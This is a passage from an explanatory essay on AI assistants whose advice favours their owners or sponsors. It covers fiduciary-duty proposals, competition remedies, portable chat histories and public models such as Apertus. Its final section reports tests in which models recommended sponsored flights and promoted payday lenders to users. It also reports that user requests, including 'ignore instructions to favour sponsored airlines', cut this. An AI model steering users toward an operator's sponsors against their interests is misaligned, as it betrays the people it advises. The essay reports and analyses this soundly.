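None of these laws clearly covers advice that is true, unpaid and still slanted towards the owner's interests. Lawyers and doctors face stricter rules because they are fiduciaries, which means the law requires them to act in their clients' interests. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the Yale law professor Jack Balkin argued that some online companies should have similar duties because people depend on them, reveal a great deal to them and can't easily check what they do. He also saw a constitutional advantage, since American law already limits what a lawyer or doctor may say to a client without treating those limits as censorship.

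Lina Khan, who later chaired the FTC, and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They argued that a social network's business model, which depends on keeping people scrolling, sets it against its users in a way that a doctor's usually doesn't. Directors already owe duties to shareholders, they said, so a second duty to users would either conflict with the first or be too weak to matter. They also feared that the idea would distract lawmakers from breaking up or restructuring the companies. Balkin answered that directors must obey the law while pursuing profit, and that a duty to users would be another such law.

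The objection about business models is weaker for assistants that depend on subscriptions than for those that depend on advertising. Balkin's comparison with doctors and lawyers also suits an assistant better than a news feed, because an assistant gives individual advice based on personal details.

Evidence from finance suggests that fiduciary duties can improve advice. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2019) compared sales of annuities, a retirement product, in American states with different rules for brokers. A fiduciary duty raised customers' risk-adjusted returns by about a quarter of a percentage point. The benefit would be harder to detect in advice about a job or a ballot measure, which usually has no return for researchers to calculate.

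Later writers have applied the idea to AI itself. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues, in *AI Loyalty* (2020), argue that designers should decide openly whose interests a system serves and disclose any conflicts of interest. In *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Benthall and Shekman set out steps for building a system that meets a fiduciary's duties, the first of which is to identify the person it serves.

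It is often hard to decide whose interests an assistant should serve. When a travel site pays to use a model, the site is the customer, even though the traveller is asking for advice. A duty of loyalty to the traveller would forbid recommending an expensive sponsored flight when a cheaper one is just as good, which would also change how the site makes money. Loyalty is harder to define in politics, where someone who wants to hear that their party is right may be better served by an answer that disagrees. Congress has not passed a general duty of loyalty, although Senator Brian Schatz first proposed one for online services in 2018.

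### Competition, portable histories and public models

Other remedies would give people alternative assistants to use, but competition can help only if rivals can reach users. In late 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms to keep out rival general-purpose assistants. Italy's competition authority ordered Meta to suspend the change that December, and the European Commission opened its own investigation.

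Memory also discourages switching. An assistant that has a year of information about someone's health, job and family gives more useful answers than a new one. EU law gives people a right to transfer the personal data they have given one company to another, and ChatGPT users can download their conversations. But a download may not include everything the assistant has inferred about the user, and another assistant may not be able to use the file well. The new company also receives an intimate record, which it could use to flatter the user from the first day. There is little evidence yet on whether portable histories make people more willing to leave a biased assistant.

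Publicly funded models remove the commercial motive. In September 2025 two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model with published parameters, training data and methods. Researchers can therefore search its training text for the source of a bias, which they can't do with ChatGPT or Gemini.

Public ownership brings its own risks, since a government has political interests and controls the model's budget. A board that ministers can't dismiss, like those of some public broadcasters, would reduce those risks. A public model would also need to be good enough for people to choose it.

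### What users can do

Users can act before any of these remedies arrive. *Just Ask for a Table*, released in May 2026, used Wu and colleagues' flight-booking test to check whether a short request could stop a model from favouring a sponsor. Twelve models each answered the user's original message 100 times, then 100 times with each of four additions to it.

| Request added by the user | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open-weight models | Sponsored flight recommended, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
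|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore instructions to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

Asking for a table almost eliminated sponsored recommendations. For GPT-4o, it worked better than a system prompt instruction to serve only the customer, which lowered the rate from 45% to 26%.

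The table was only partly responsible for the improvement. The successful request also told the model to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that instruction alone cut the rate to 2.4% in the open-weight models. The user had in effect made the decision and left the model to find the lowest price. Someone who cared about comfort or reliability would have to spell out that preference, and a model could still describe the sponsor's flight as more comfortable.

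The test also gave the model both flights. On a real site, the operator could leave the cheaper one out of the search results, so a table would compare only the remaining flights. People also have to know that the request is worth making, and the experiments on sponsored books suggest that most don't suspect a bias.

The table request may fail where the harm is greatest. When the study repeated Wu and colleagues' payday-lender test, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o promoted the lenders in all 200 answers, and the open-weight models did so in 95.8% of theirs. The researchers didn't try the table request in this test, but they argue that someone in financial distress is unlikely to shop around. A table of payday lenders might also leave out the better choice, which could be a credit union or no loan at all.

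Answers to political questions can't be checked against a simple measure like the lowest price. A voter can ask for a table of two candidates' positions, or put the same question to two assistants with different owners. Either may reveal something that a single answer left out, although the assistant still chooses which issues go into the table.
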